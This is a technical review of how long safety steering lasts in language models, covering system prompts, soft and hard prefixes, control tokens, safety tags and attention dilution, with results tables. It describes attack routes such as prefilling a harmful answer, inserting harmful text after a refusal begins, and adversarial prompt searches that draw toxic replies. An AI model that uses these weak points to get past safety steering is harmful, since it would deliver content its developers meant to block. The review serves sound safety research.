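# How durable is prefix-based safety steering over long generations?

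## What a safety prefix is and how it can stop working

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies that run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude on these models want the continuations to be safe, which may mean free of abuse or of practical help with a crime. One easy way to steer a model toward safe text is to put a prefix before the text it will generate. A developer can use an instruction, a special symbol, or the first words of the answer itself as the prefix. The prefix stays the same length while the text after it may grow to hundreds of words or dozens of exchanges, and its influence on that text can weaken or disappear along the way.

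### How a model uses what came before

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A sampling rule picks one, and the pick joins the text before the next step begins. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, write the probability of a text $x$ of $n$ tokens, given a prefix $c$, as a product:

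$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c)$$

Here $x_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before position $i$. The prefix $c$ appears in every factor, so formally the thousandth token depends on it just as the first does, as long as the prefix still fits in the context window (the maximum length of text the model can take in). But $x_{<i}$ grows with each step and $c$ does not, so the prefix's weight relative to the rest of the text changes.

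Attention does this weighing. It is the central component of the Transformer, the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced and that most language models now use. For the position it is working on, the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token so far, which reflects how relevant that token is to this position. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights:

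$$w_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The attention weights are positive and sum to one, and the model blends information from the tokens in those proportions. Later tokens get no weight, so a token can influence only the tokens that come after it.

Because attention weights have a fixed total, a new token lowers the weights on prefix tokens even if their scores stay the same. For example, if three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them about 67%, 24% and 9% of the attention. If a fourth token arrives with a score of 2, the first token's weight drops to 40%, although its score hasn't changed. The prefix's attention share is the sum of the weights on all its tokens.

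Not every model computes attention weights this way. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes a variant with an extra learned term in the denominator, so the token weights no longer sum to one. Sparse attention, the subject of *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025), can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero, so they don't reduce the weight on other tokens.

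Attention share is also an incomplete measure of influence. Each layer of a model computes attention in several parallel "heads", so any single figure for the share is either an average across heads and layers or a selection from them. A prefix can also act indirectly, because it shapes the model's internal representations of the tokens that follow it, and later tokens draw on those representations. A low share late in a text is therefore a reason to suspect that the steering has weakened, but only checking the text itself can confirm it.

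### The forms a prefix can take

The oldest kind of prefix covered here is the control token, a special token that training has tied to some property of the text after it. A 2016 translation system used such tokens to mark languages (Clive, Cao and Rei, 2021, *Control Prefixes for Parameter-Efficient Text Generation*). In 2019, a team at Salesforce Research applied the idea to general text with CTRL, putting a code in front of each training sequence to show where the text came from, such as Wikipedia or Amazon reviews. The model had 55 control codes. Given the prompt "A knife", it produced a scene with a scream under the horror code and a positive customer review under the reviews code.

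In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) applied control tokens to safety. They scored each sentence of the training text for toxicity and put a "good" token before the acceptable sentences and a "bad" token before the others. To get non-toxic text from the trained model, they prompted it with the "good" token.

A control token has to be part of the model's training, but a soft prefix can be added to a model that is already trained. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) wanted to adapt one large model to many tasks without storing a full copy for each. They started from the observation that context steers a model. For example, "Obama" becomes much more probable after "Barack". They trained a short series of vectors to put in front of the text, rather than searching for the right words, and left the model's own parameters unchanged. Later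 tokens can attend to these vectors as if they were words. One such prefix made GPT-2 turn tables of data into sentences, so an entry listing Starbucks as a coffee shop would become "Starbucks serves coffee." The vectors don't correspond to actual words, so nobody can tell what a soft prefix does by reading it. Prefix-tuning places them at every layer of the model, where they enter each attention computation.

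A hard prefix is written in ordinary language. *LaPA²* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "A positive text:", and a safety version can be as short as "Very nontoxic:". A hard prefix can also describe what the developer wants to avoid. Some methods run the model with and without such a prefix, compare the two sets of probabilities, and push the output away from whatever the prefix made more likely.

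In a chatbot, the usual hard prefix is the system prompt, the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests system prompts such as "Always reply in French". Unlike other hard prefixes, a system prompt has a rank in priority as well as a position in the text. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it wants its models to follow a chain of command that covers its own instructions, those of developers and those of users.

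The last form is part of the answer itself. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) points out that refusals from safety-trained models tend to start with stock phrases such as "I cannot" or "I apologize". Those few tokens act as a prefix to the rest of the reply. Early-token steering means making an answer safe by controlling its opening. Training can make the model likely to choose the opening itself, or someone can write the opening for it, which is called prefilling. Attackers can also use prefilling, by supplying the start of a harmful answer. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* tells developers that models from Claude 4.6 onwards reject requests with a prefilled final reply. People who run an open model on their own machines can still prefill its replies.

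### Four ways the steering can fail

The simplest way a safety prefix can fail is that its influence fades. As the output gets longer, a prefix of fixed length tends to receive a smaller share of attention (attention dilution), and the text may lose the intended property even though nothing in it opposes the prefix. For example, a review that began warmly might turn neutral.

The model's own text can also lead it away from the safety prefix. Each token it generates becomes input for the next, and models tend to continue in the direction the text has already taken. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, call this autoregressive consistency. Their formal definition requires that, for any small number $\epsilon$, there is a position $t_c$ in the text after which the model gives each next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$. They acknowledge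 that this is an idealisation, because ordinary prose can usually continue in several equivalent wordings. Early-token steering relies on the tendency to stay consistent, since a reply that begins as a refusal usually continues as one. The same tendency sustains harmful replies, so unlucky sampling of the first tokens can decide the rest. This danger is greatest under shallow alignment, where safety training has changed the model's behaviour mainly over those first tokens.

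Third, somebody else's text can override the prefix. A user may give an instruction that contradicts the system prompt, or an attacker with access to the answer may insert a harmful passage after a refusal has begun. Lyu and colleagues argue that consistency plays a role here too, since a model can start following a harmful course at any point in its output. This failure partly overlaps with the previous one. In prefilling, for example, an outsider writes the opening of the answer in the model's place, so researchers can use it to study what happens when the model's own opening goes wrong.

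Steering may also weaken over the turns of a conversation. Li and colleagues call a model's gradual failure to follow its system prompt "instruction drift". Length plays some part, but the other speaker also keeps adding text that the model would not have produced itself, which doesn't happen in a single long answer. That text may steer the model in another direction.

A prefix that works under one of these conditions may fail under another, so each condition needs its own test. For example, a system prompt might keep a chatbot writing in French throughout a very long essay but stop working after ten messages from a user who writes in English.

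| Failure | What the experimenter varies | What the experimenter checks |
|---|---|---|
| Fading with length | Length of a single output, under the same prefix and prompt | Whether the intended property is still there at each length, or in the later part of the text |
| The model's own text leads elsewhere | The first tokens of the answer | Whether the rest of the answer is harmful |
| Later text overrides the prefix | Content and position of the added text | Whether the output returns to its safe course |
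| Weakening across turns | Number of exchanges before a standard test question | Whether the reply to that question still obeys the instruction |

Results from long conversations are the hardest to interpret because all four failures can occur in them at once. If a chatbot gives in after an hour of argument, the cause may be the argument or just the length of the conversation. Comparing it with an equally long conversation on a neutral subject would help distinguish the two.

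### How researchers measure it

Researchers usually measure control over generated text by attribute accuracy, the percentage of outputs that an automatic classifier assigns to the intended category, such as positive reviews or sports news. Toxicity experiments often report an average toxicity score instead. Both measures depend on the classifier, which can be less reliable on long texts. Korbak and colleagues split their training documents into sentences before scoring them because their toxicity classifier was trained on short documents, mostly comments. A single score for a whole text also doesn't show where control was lost, which is a serious limitation when measuring durability.

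The main measure for harmful requests is the attack success rate, the percentage of these requests that get a harmful answer under a given attack. Qi and colleagues call the same percentage the harmfulness rate when there is no attack. They use 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories and have another model, GPT-4, judge each output.

The refusal rate is the percentage of requests that the model declines. Subtracting it from 100% does not necessarily give the attack success rate, because a reply that is not a refusal may still be useless or harmless. *Recoverable but Unused* (2026) found that counting every on-topic reply as harmful compliance overstated the actual harm. Scoring can also understate harm, because a method that checks only the opening of an answer will record a refusal when the answer apologizes and then gives the harmful content.

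A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, but it would be useless. Researchers therefore also measure over-refusal, the rate at which a model refuses harmless requests. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025), for example, tracks over-refusal during training alongside the success rate of prefilling attacks.

Steering can also damage the writing. The common check is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a separate reference model $q$:

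$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log q(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the reference model was, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if 20 tokens were equally likely. More fluent text usually has lower perplexity, but so does repetitive text, because it is easy to predict. Yang and colleagues therefore also report the variety of words and phrases. They use different reference models for their small and large systems, so perplexities can't be compared between the two.

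The remaining measure looks at probabilities before any token is chosen. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two models' predictions for the next token. If model $P$ gives token $v$ the probability $P(v)$ and model $Q$ gives it $Q(v)$, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_{v} P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two models' predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. Swapping the models generally changes its value. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, one of which begins a refusal. If a safety-trained model gives that token a probability of 0.9 and the original model gives it 0.1, the divergence is about 1.76 (with natural logarithms).

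Qi and colleagues feed both models the same harmful answer and compute the divergence at each token position. The resulting curve shows how far into an answer safety training has changed the model's predictions. *SAVeR²* (2026) also uses this method, averaging the divergence over many examples at each position. It does this separately for safety-related and general requests, because good safety training should change the model's predictions mainly on the safety-related ones. A large divergence shows only that the two models differ, so the attack success rate is needed to determine whether the newer one is safer.

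## Text controlled by a prefix, from 64 to 512 tokens

Yang, Chen and colleagues tested whether a prefix's control fades as text gets longer, using six prefix methods on models with 355 million to 13 billion parameters. They generated texts of 64, 128, 256, 384 and 512 tokens and checked whether the texts kept a requested sentiment, stayed on a requested topic or avoided toxic language. Control over sentiment and topic usually weakened with length. Toxicity, the only one of the three that concerns safety, mostly stayed level. They also proposed a correction, LaPA², that gives the prefix more attention as the text grows.

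The original tests of these methods were too short to reveal much fading. *Air-Decoding* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) generated 50 tokens at a time. *PREADD* (Pei, Yang and Klein, 2023) used 32 tokens for toxicity and 64 for sentiment.

### Why the prefix's share falls

Suppose the prefix has $l_p$ tokens and the whole sequence so far, prefix included, has $l$. If every token has the same attention score, softmax gives each one a weight of $1/l$, so the prefix's attention share is

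$$A = \frac{l_p}{l}$$

A 20-token prefix followed by 64 tokens of text gets 20/84, or about 24%, of the attention. After 512 tokens of text, it gets 20/532, or about 4%.

Real scores are not equal, but the argument survives under a weaker condition. Let $\rho$ be the average of $e^{z}$ over the prefix tokens divided by its average over all the other tokens. The share is then

$$A = \frac{\rho\, l_p}{\rho\, l_p + (l - l_p)}$$

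As long as $\rho$ stays within fixed bounds, the share still shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/l$ once the text is long. If each prefix token counted five times as much as each other token, the prefix's share in the example above would fall from 61% to 16%. The prefix could avoid dilution only if the model kept raising its relative score as the text grew. Yang, Chen and colleagues measured the share during generation and found that it fell in both GPT-2 Medium and the much larger LLaMA-2 7B. Li and colleagues report a similar decline across the turns of a dialogue.

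The LaPA² correction adds $\alpha \log(l/l_p)$ to the score of every prefix token, in every layer and attention head, just before softmax. Because softmax exponentiates the scores, this multiplies the prefix's unnormalised weight by $(l/l_p)^{\alpha}$. With equal scores and $r = l/l_p$, the corrected share is

$$A' = \frac{r^{\alpha}}{r^{\alpha} + r - 1}$$

With $\alpha = 1/2$, the 20-token prefix gets about 39% at 84 tokens and 17% at 532, so its share still falls, but more slowly. With $\alpha = 1$, the share approaches one half. With $\alpha = 2$, it rises with length from 85% to 97%, leaving little for the text. The correction needs no training or extra passes through the model, but it requires access to the attention scores.

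### Six ways of using a prefix

All six methods steer a model that has already been pretrained, unlike control tokens, which are tied to an attribute during pretraining. The simplest, GPT-2+Prefix, puts the prefix before the prompt and generates the continuation with GPT-2 Medium. NegPrompt does the same with larger models, using "Very nontoxic:" as the prefix. The other four compare or combine several sets of probabilities before choosing each token. Con-Prefix, for example, contrasts prefixes for different attributes.

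Air-Decoding runs GPT-2 once for each attribute, say with a positive and a negative prefix, and once with no prefix. It uses the prefixed versions to estimate how likely the text is to have the wanted attribute $a$ if a given token comes next. It then adjusts the unprefixed model's probabilities:

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, a) \propto P(a \mid x_{1:t})^{\omega}\, P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The exponent $\omega$ sets the strength of control. Zhong and colleagues found that in earlier methods of this kind, fluency collapsed once the strength passed a critical value, because the attribute term was high for words such as "good" even where they were ungrammatical. In their example, the model continues the words "The painting". The positive version gives "good" a probability of 0.1 and the negative version gives it 0.01, so the attribute term for "good" is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or about 0.91. For "of", the probabilities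 are 0.03 and 0.05, so the term is 0.375. Air-Decoding replaces each probability $p$ with $-1/\ln p$ before comparing them. The terms become about 0.67 for "good" and 0.46 for "of", so "good" keeps its advantage but "of" is more likely to be chosen than before.

PREADD uses a prefix $r$ that encourages toxic text and steers the output away from it. At the strength that Pei and colleagues used for toxicity, the rule is

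$$P(x_t) \propto \frac{P(x_t \mid x_{<t})^2}{P(x_t \mid r, x_{<t})}$$

If the toxic prefix raises a token's probability from 2% to 8%, PREADD cuts its weight to 0.5%. A token with a 2% probability with or without the prefix keeps its weight. The formula implies that if the toxic prefix loses its influence, the output returns to that of the unsteered model, because the two probabilities become equal.

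The sixth method is Palette, introduced in *Palette of Language Models* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It gives the same model several prompts, which ask for non-toxic, positive and fluent text, and combines the resulting log-probabilities with those of the unprompted model. The weight on each prompted version changes from token to token, which is meant to stop overlapping attributes from cancelling each other. In the original tests, on replies to 4chan posts, Palette reduced average toxicity from 0.270 to 0.159 for LLaMA-2 7B and from 0.250 to 0.186 for Pythia 12B.

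### Sentiment and topic fade, but unevenly

Yang, Chen and colleagues steered GPT-2 Medium with ordinary words such as "Very positive:" as prefixes for sentiment and with 20-token soft prefixes for topic. They also tested FreeCtrl, which adjusts the model's internal activations and has no prefix to dilute. The table shows the percentage of texts generated without the LaPA² correction that a classifier placed in the requested category. Random guessing would score about 50% on sentiment and 25% on topic, which has four categories.

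| Task | Method | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-2+Prefix | 67.53 | 68.13 | 64.60 |
| Sentiment | Con-Prefix | 83.73 | 82.53 | 79.07 |
| Sentiment | Air-Decoding | 96.07 | 94.00 | 89.07 |
| Sentiment | FreeCtrl (no prefix) | 94.80 | 97.60 | 98.47 |
| Topic | GPT-2+Prefix | 70.83 | 71.25 | 70.33 |
| Topic | Con-Prefix | 88.68 | 77.28 | 69.15 |
| Topic | Air-Decoding | 96.23 | 87.00 | 81.18 |
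| Topic | FreeCtrl (no prefix) | 74.43 | 63.98 | 62.95 |

Air-Decoding lost seven points on sentiment and fifteen on topic. Each sentiment score is based on 1,500 texts (100 for each of 15 prompts), so a seven-point fall is unlikely to be due to chance, although a difference of one or two points could be.

A score for a whole text understates how much the prefix's effect weakens, because a 512-token text includes the early part where the prefix is still strong. The study therefore scored the two halves of the 512-token texts separately. Relevance to the requested attribute was 92.47% in the first half and 74.93% in the second. The halves are equally long, so this gap can't come from the classifier being less accurate on longer texts.

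The decline could still have causes other than attention dilution. FreeCtrl, which uses no prefix, lost more than eleven points on topic, perhaps because long texts tend to wander from their subject, but it improved on sentiment. GPT-2+Prefix, which depends most directly on its prefix, barely declined on topic and lost only three points on sentiment. The prefix's share of attention drops several-fold between 64 and 512 tokens, so if that share alone determined control, the scores of GPT-2+Prefix should have fallen clearly.

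The wording of the prefix mattered more than the length of the text. At 256 tokens, Air-Decoding reached 94.00% with "Very positive:", 86.47% with "Positive:" and 78.47% with "A positive text:", a range of more than 15 points. Yang, Chen and colleagues suggest that words such as "A" and "text" draw attention away from the word that carries the instruction.

### Toxicity mostly stays level

For toxicity, the study generated 20 continuations for each of 203 text openings. Zhong and colleagues had selected these openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of prompts with toxicity scores, by keeping those labelled "challenging" and removing any that scored above 0.5. Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer, rated the continuations. The table gives its average score at 64 and 512 tokens, on a scale from 0 to 100, again without the LaPA² correction. DATG is another comparison method that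 steers without a prefix.

| Method | LLaMA-2 7B | Pythia 12B | LLaMA-2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| NegPrompt | 39.29 → 37.55 | 44.09 → 42.94 | 38.17 → 36.52 |
| PREADD | 29.72 → 27.96 | 36.23 → 36.63 | 34.80 → 33.34 |
| Palette | 42.86 → 41.19 | 22.04 → 43.14 | 43.26 → 41.81 |
| DATG (no prefix) | 33.34 → 33.84 | 19.96 → 42.88 | 36.00 → 35.08 |

In eight of the nine combinations of three prefix methods and three models, toxicity changed by less than two points between the shortest and longest texts, and in seven of those eight it fell. The researchers measured the prefix's share of attention for NegPrompt and PREADD on LLaMA-2 7B, and it fell steadily for both. Dilution can therefore happen without a visible rise in toxicity.

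A flat line may mean that control lasted, or that steering had little effect from the start. The study doesn't report results for an unsteered model, which would help to tell these apart. Pei and colleagues did report them when they introduced NegPrompt and PREADD. On 1,000 highly toxic prompts, unsteered OPT-6.7B had an average toxicity of 0.375. NegPrompt, which tells the model not to write toxic text, raised this to 0.441, while PREADD lowered it to 0.299. OPT-6.7B wasn't trained to follow instructions, so it may have responded to the toxic vocabulary in the prefix rather than to the request to avoid it.

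In the LaPA² study, NegPrompt had a different wording, "Very nontoxic:", and may have worked better there. Giving that prefix more attention lowered toxicity by 1.7 to 4.2 points, so the prefix probably steered the text away from toxicity. But if dilution had been weakening the prefix, the extra attention should have helped more in longer texts, and it didn't do so consistently. On LLaMA-2 7B, it lowered toxicity by 2.1 points at 64 tokens and 1.7 at 512.

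The evidence for lasting control is stronger for PREADD. Its toxicity score on LLaMA-2 7B was about 10 points lower than NegPrompt's at both 64 and 512 tokens. If both prefixes had stopped working early, both methods would then have produced text much like the unsteered model's, and the gap should have narrowed. But these scores cover whole texts, so a clean opening could hide some later toxicity.

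The prompt may also be losing its influence. In this task, the pressure towards toxic text comes largely from the prompt, which has a fixed length like the prefix, so both may weaken as the text grows. Another of the study's experiments fits this explanation. Raising the attention on the prompt as well as on the prefix increased PREADD's toxicity at 256 tokens from 27.05 to 35.23. For sentiment, the prompts were neutral phrases such as "Once upon a time", so a weakening prompt would do less to offset a weakening prefix.

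The exception is Palette on Pythia 12B, where toxicity almost doubled from 22.04 to 43.14. Dilution is a poor explanation, because DATG has no prefix and its toxicity on the same model rose by nearly the same amount. Palette's toxicity also rose, from 19.07 to 40.08, with the correction at $\alpha = 2$, which should keep most of the attention on the prefix. At 64 tokens Palette had a perplexity of 132.78 on this model, against 34.74 for NegPrompt, and by 512 tokens its text was highly repetitive. Its low toxicity at the start may have come from garbled text rather than successful steering.

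These results support the claim that some prefix methods stop controlling sentiment and topic within a few hundred tokens on a small model. They don't support a general claim that safety control fades with length. The study measured sentiment and topic across lengths only on GPT-2 Medium, and toxicity across lengths only on models with at least 7 billion parameters. It therefore can't show whether toxicity is easier to control for longer or whether larger models follow a prefix better. Running the sentiment test on LLaMA-2 would help to settle this.

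The choice of models also limits how far the results apply to current chatbots. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and Pythia and LLaMA-2 from 2023. Yang, Chen and colleagues leave longer texts from instruction-tuned models to future work. Their longest outputs are 512 tokens, or roughly 400 English words, which is shorter than many chatbot answers. If attention scores were equal, a 20-token prefix would get only 1% of the attention in a 2,000-token sequence, so the test stops well before dilution becomes extreme.

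### What stronger control costs

At 512 tokens, the LaPA² correction raised Air-Decoding's sentiment accuracy from 89.07% to 94.27%, recovering about three-quarters of the accuracy lost between 64 and 512 tokens. It also raised perplexity from 21.74 to 33.67. At 64 tokens, where there was little accuracy to recover, perplexity rose almost as much, from 26.98 to 36.62, for an accuracy gain of 1.6 points.

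Most of that gain may not come from the prefix. For Air-Decoding, the correction also raises attention on the user's prompt in the unprefixed model. In a test at 256 tokens, raising attention on the prefix alone increased accuracy from 94.00% to 95.40% and left perplexity almost unchanged. Raising attention on the prompt as well brought accuracy to 98.07% and perplexity to 33.89. The added attention on the prompt therefore accounted for most of the improvement and nearly all of the rise in perplexity, which weakens the case that dilution of the prefix was the main problem. The evidence for dilution is better with GPT-2+Prefix, where raising attention on the prefix alone increased accuracy from 68.13% to 76.87%. However, a fixed boost that ignored the length of the text did slightly better, at 79.13%, though with higher perplexity, so GPT-2+Prefix may have needed a stronger prefix at every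 length.

A boost that grows too quickly ruins the text. When the researchers added a bonus proportional to length instead of its logarithm, Air-Decoding's perplexity reached 377 and its accuracy fell to 89.40%. Pei and colleagues report that PREADD's output also tends to degenerate when the strength goes above 2.5 in either direction. The problem persists with newer reasoning models and other ways of steering. The method in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) changes a model's internal activations, and the model repeats itself when the change is too strong. The paper sets the strength by starting high and stepping down until the repetition stops.

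Perplexity can hide this kind of damage because repetition lowers it. It also depends on length. *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) found that short texts tend to have higher perplexity than long ones. In *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022), putting a long string of nonsense words in front of a sensible sentence reduced its perplexity from 17.21 to 5.85. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) gives perplexity little weight because it disagreed so badly with a separate measure of coherence.

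The fall in Air-Decoding's perplexity from 26.98 at 64 tokens to 21.74 at 512 is therefore not evidence that its longer texts were more fluent. Comparing texts of the same length is more reliable, especially alongside a diversity score. Dist-3, one of the scores in the LaPA² study, is the proportion of three-word sequences that are distinct, so repetition lowers it. The table shows the correction's effect at 512 tokens.

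| Method, task and model | Perplexity | Dist-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Air-Decoding, sentiment, GPT-2 Medium | 21.74 → 33.67 | 0.78 → 0.79 |
| GPT-2+Prefix, topic, GPT-2 Medium | 12.51 → 9.23 | 0.56 → 0.37 |
| PREADD, toxicity, LLaMA-2 7B | 11.34 → 5.99 | 0.71 → 0.68 |
| Palette, toxicity, LLaMA-2 7B | 5.86 → 22.90 | 0.49 → 0.36 |

The large drop in GPT-2+Prefix's diversity on topic suggests that its text became more repetitive, rather than more fluent as it seems. Palette reduced toxicity by 2.5 points but got worse on both measures. PREADD's diversity held up fairly well, and Yang, Chen and colleagues take its lower perplexity as a sign that the method makes better use of its prefix, but lower perplexity alone isn't enough to show this. Air-Decoding's text became less predictable without becoming more repetitive, which could mean clumsier writing or just less common wording.

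Three human annotators rated 100 samples per task on a five-point scale, covering GPT-2+Prefix on sentiment and Air-Decoding on topic. The correction raised the average relevance score by 0.22 and 0.24 points, while fluency stayed about the same or improved slightly. The rise in perplexity therefore probably overstates the harm to text quality in those two settings. GPT-4o, rather than human annotators, rated the toxicity samples.

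### Keeping the instruction close to every token

Before LaPA², researchers had tried to solve the distance problem by changing the model's architecture. In *Fine-Grained Controllable Text Generation Using Non-Residual Prompting*, Carlsson, Öhman and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-2 Large to write 32 tokens that included a given set of words. It used 72.2% of the words with an ordinary prompt, but 57.0% when it also had to continue a three-sentence context.

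Their remedy is a second model that processes the instruction and supplies a fresh copy of it at every step. The main model keeps two streams of information. One processes the text as if there were no instruction. The other attends to both the text and the instruction, and produces the next token. Later steps can't attend to this second stream, so the instruction affects them only through the tokens already produced and the fresh copy at each step. An adjustment makes the instruction equally usable at any position. With this design, GPT-2 Large used 98.4% of the words without the context and 96.9% with it.

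*Controllable Text Generation with Residual Memory Transformer* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a small add-on network whose predictions are added to those of the unchanged main model. One attention layer in the network looks only at the instruction, so that layer's attention stays on the instruction as the text grows. In single-sentence tests of word inclusion, adding extra context reduced the share of requested words the method used from 93.1% to 91.8%. On the same kind of test, the share fell from 93.0% to 81.0% for Carlsson and colleagues' method and from 90.2% to 82.2% for ChatGPT with an ordinary prompt.

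Unlike LaPA², both designs need training. Pre-training the Residual Memory Transformer for GPT-2 Large took about 30 hours on one GPU, and each task then required fine-tuning. The tests of both designs added text before the output instead of lengthening the output, so they show that an instruction can still work after an intervening passage, but not that it keeps working throughout a 512-token answer.

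Another option is to repeat the steering during the answer. *VERS* (2026) adds a vector to a reasoning model's internal state at about 36 paragraph breaks in each answer to reduce expressions of doubt. It removed 99–100% of the detected doubt at every position up to the fiftieth paragraph, while a random vector of the same size had little effect. However, *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) found that repetition may add little for controlling how a model answers harmful requests. On OLMo 3 7B, steering only a short opening kept most of the control gained by steering the whole answer and harmed the model's general abilities less. In one example, the researchers changed the model's internal state only at the last token of the prompt. The model began its answer with "Sorry" and continued to refuse without further steering.

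## Safety tokens and safety prefixes learned in training

Most of the prefixes in the 512-token tests were ordinary words, such as "Very positive:", and the models had no special training to follow them. A developer can instead use training to link a prefix to safe text, either by labeling good and bad text during pretraining or by training a soft prefix for a finished model and distributing it as a safety patch. Both methods have reduced toxic or harmful output severalfold, but the evidence comes mostly from short, single answers, which are a poor test of how long the effect lasts.

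### A label on every sentence

Korbak and colleagues, who marked each training sentence as "good" or "bad", trained models of 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens of text. A document with sentences $x^1,\dots,x^m$ and labels $c^1,\dots,c^m$ became the sequence

$$c^1\,x^1\,c^2\,x^2\cdots c^m\,x^m$$

The model learned to predict all of the training data, including the labels. Toxic sentences stayed in the data, so the model could still learn from them, but it learned to predict them after "bad" and not after "good".

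Korbak and colleagues found that labelling every sentence worked substantially better than giving one label to a longer stretch of text, as CTRL does. A document label is often wrong for part of the document. If a long article contains a single insult, the label either marks the whole article as "bad" or marks the insult as "good".

Sentence labels also change how far into the text the model learns to apply a label. With a single label per document, the model has to use that label in its predictions through the end of the text. With sentence labels, the relevant label is never more than a sentence away, and the next sentence may have the opposite one. Training therefore gives the model little reason to use the first "good" token when predicting the tenth sentence, except that toxic sentences tend to occur together.

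A document label can reduce toxicity. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each web page's domain name before its text for the first 90% of pretraining. With Wikipedia's domain name as a prefix, the model's output was several times less toxic than that of a conventionally trained model with no prefix. The same prefix also helped the conventional model, so only part of the gain came from training with domain names. The samples were 10 to 128 tokens long.

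### One "good" token, then none

Korbak and colleagues start each generation with a single "good" token. In the toxicity task, they then set the probability of both the "good" and "bad" tokens to zero at every later step. This keeps the labels out of the finished text and prevents a switch to "bad", but it also leaves every sentence after the first unlabelled. In training, the researchers left only 1% of sentences unlabelled.

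They used a different rule for Python code, where the aim was to follow a style guide. They blocked only the "bad" token, so the model could put a new "good" token before each line. They deleted those tokens afterwards. The two tasks measure different things, so comparing them can't show whether renewing the token makes control last longer.

A formula from Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, helps to explain the risk. They describe a model that has to infer from the context what kind of text it is writing. Applied to an unlabelled sentence, with $x$ for the next words and $h$ for everything before them, the formula becomes

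$$p(x \mid h) = p(x \mid h, \text{good})\,p(\text{good} \mid h) + p(x \mid h, \text{bad})\,p(\text{bad} \mid h)$$

Suppose a sentence is toxic 0.1% of the time under "good" and 30% of the time under "bad". If the context makes "bad" 1% likely, the next sentence has about a 0.4% chance of being toxic. If hostile text raises the likelihood of "bad" to 50%, that chance rises to 15%. The opening "good" token lowers the likelihood of "bad" because it is part of the context, but it is subject to attention dilution like any other short prefix.

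### Toxicity, capability and hostile prompts

Korbak and colleagues generated 4,096 texts without a prompt from each model. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after pretraining with labels, about 92% lower. The texts were only 10 to 128 tokens long, or about 100 words at most, so this result can't show whether the "good" token loses its effect over long generations.

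The labels reduced capability only slightly. After further training on eight language-understanding tasks, the labelled model averaged 71.4 points and the conventional one 72.1, a gap about as large as the variation between repeated runs. The labelled model's vocabulary was somewhat less varied, though its texts were not noticeably more repetitive. In the separate experiment on code, the labels reduced capability more.

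In the adversarial test, the researchers searched for prompts that drew toxic replies. In each of ten rounds, another language model wrote new prompts modelled on the most successful ones so far, and the researchers averaged the toxicity of 512 replies to each. The "good" token came before the prompt, so the hostile text was between the token and the reply. The worst prompt for the conventional model produced an average toxicity of 0.96, and the worst prompt for the labelled model produced 0.16.

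The label still had a strong effect when hostile text followed it, but the protection was incomplete. Average toxicity was still rising after ten rounds, so a longer search would probably have found worse prompts. A competing method, which trains the model to give toxic sentences a low probability, held toxicity on its worst prompt to 0.008 but did worse on the language tasks, with 68.8 points.

Replies in this test were only 10 to 64 tokens long. The ten rounds were rounds of searching, not turns of a conversation, and Korbak and colleagues ran no multi-turn test. The durability of their "good" token has therefore not been measured beyond 128 tokens or in dialogue.

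### Safety tags in later models

Later researchers changed both what the tags mark and how the model uses them. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tagged only unsafe text, inserting a warning tag at random positions about once every 20 tokens. During generation, they use the tag to guide a search method called SafeBeam rather than putting it in front of the output. At each step, SafeBeam keeps several candidate continuations and computes the probability that the warning tag comes next in each. It discards the half with the highest probabilities and chooses among the rest by ordinary likelihood.

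SafeBeam repeats this check at every token, so it doesn't need a fixed prefix that could lose attention. But the check still depends on the tag's probability remaining a reliable warning late in a text.

Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and then fine-tuned them on maths problems, because even harmless fine-tuning can erode safety training. After this fine-tuning, a conventionally pretrained model had an attack success rate of 38.8%. Pretraining only on the safest text raised the rate to 43.8%, which supports keeping some harmful material and marking it. Rewriting harmful pages with explanations and adding refusals and moral lessons lowered the rate to 20.0%. Adding the tags and SafeBeam lowered it further, to 8.4%. When the researchers introduced the tags only after pretraining, the rate was about 30%.

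SafeBeam may also make a model refuse harmless requests. Maini and colleagues tested 300 harmless requests on sensitive subjects and found no increase in refusals from safety pretraining, although their introduction mentions a modest effect on helpfulness. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found slightly more over-refusal with SafeBeam when tagging began early.

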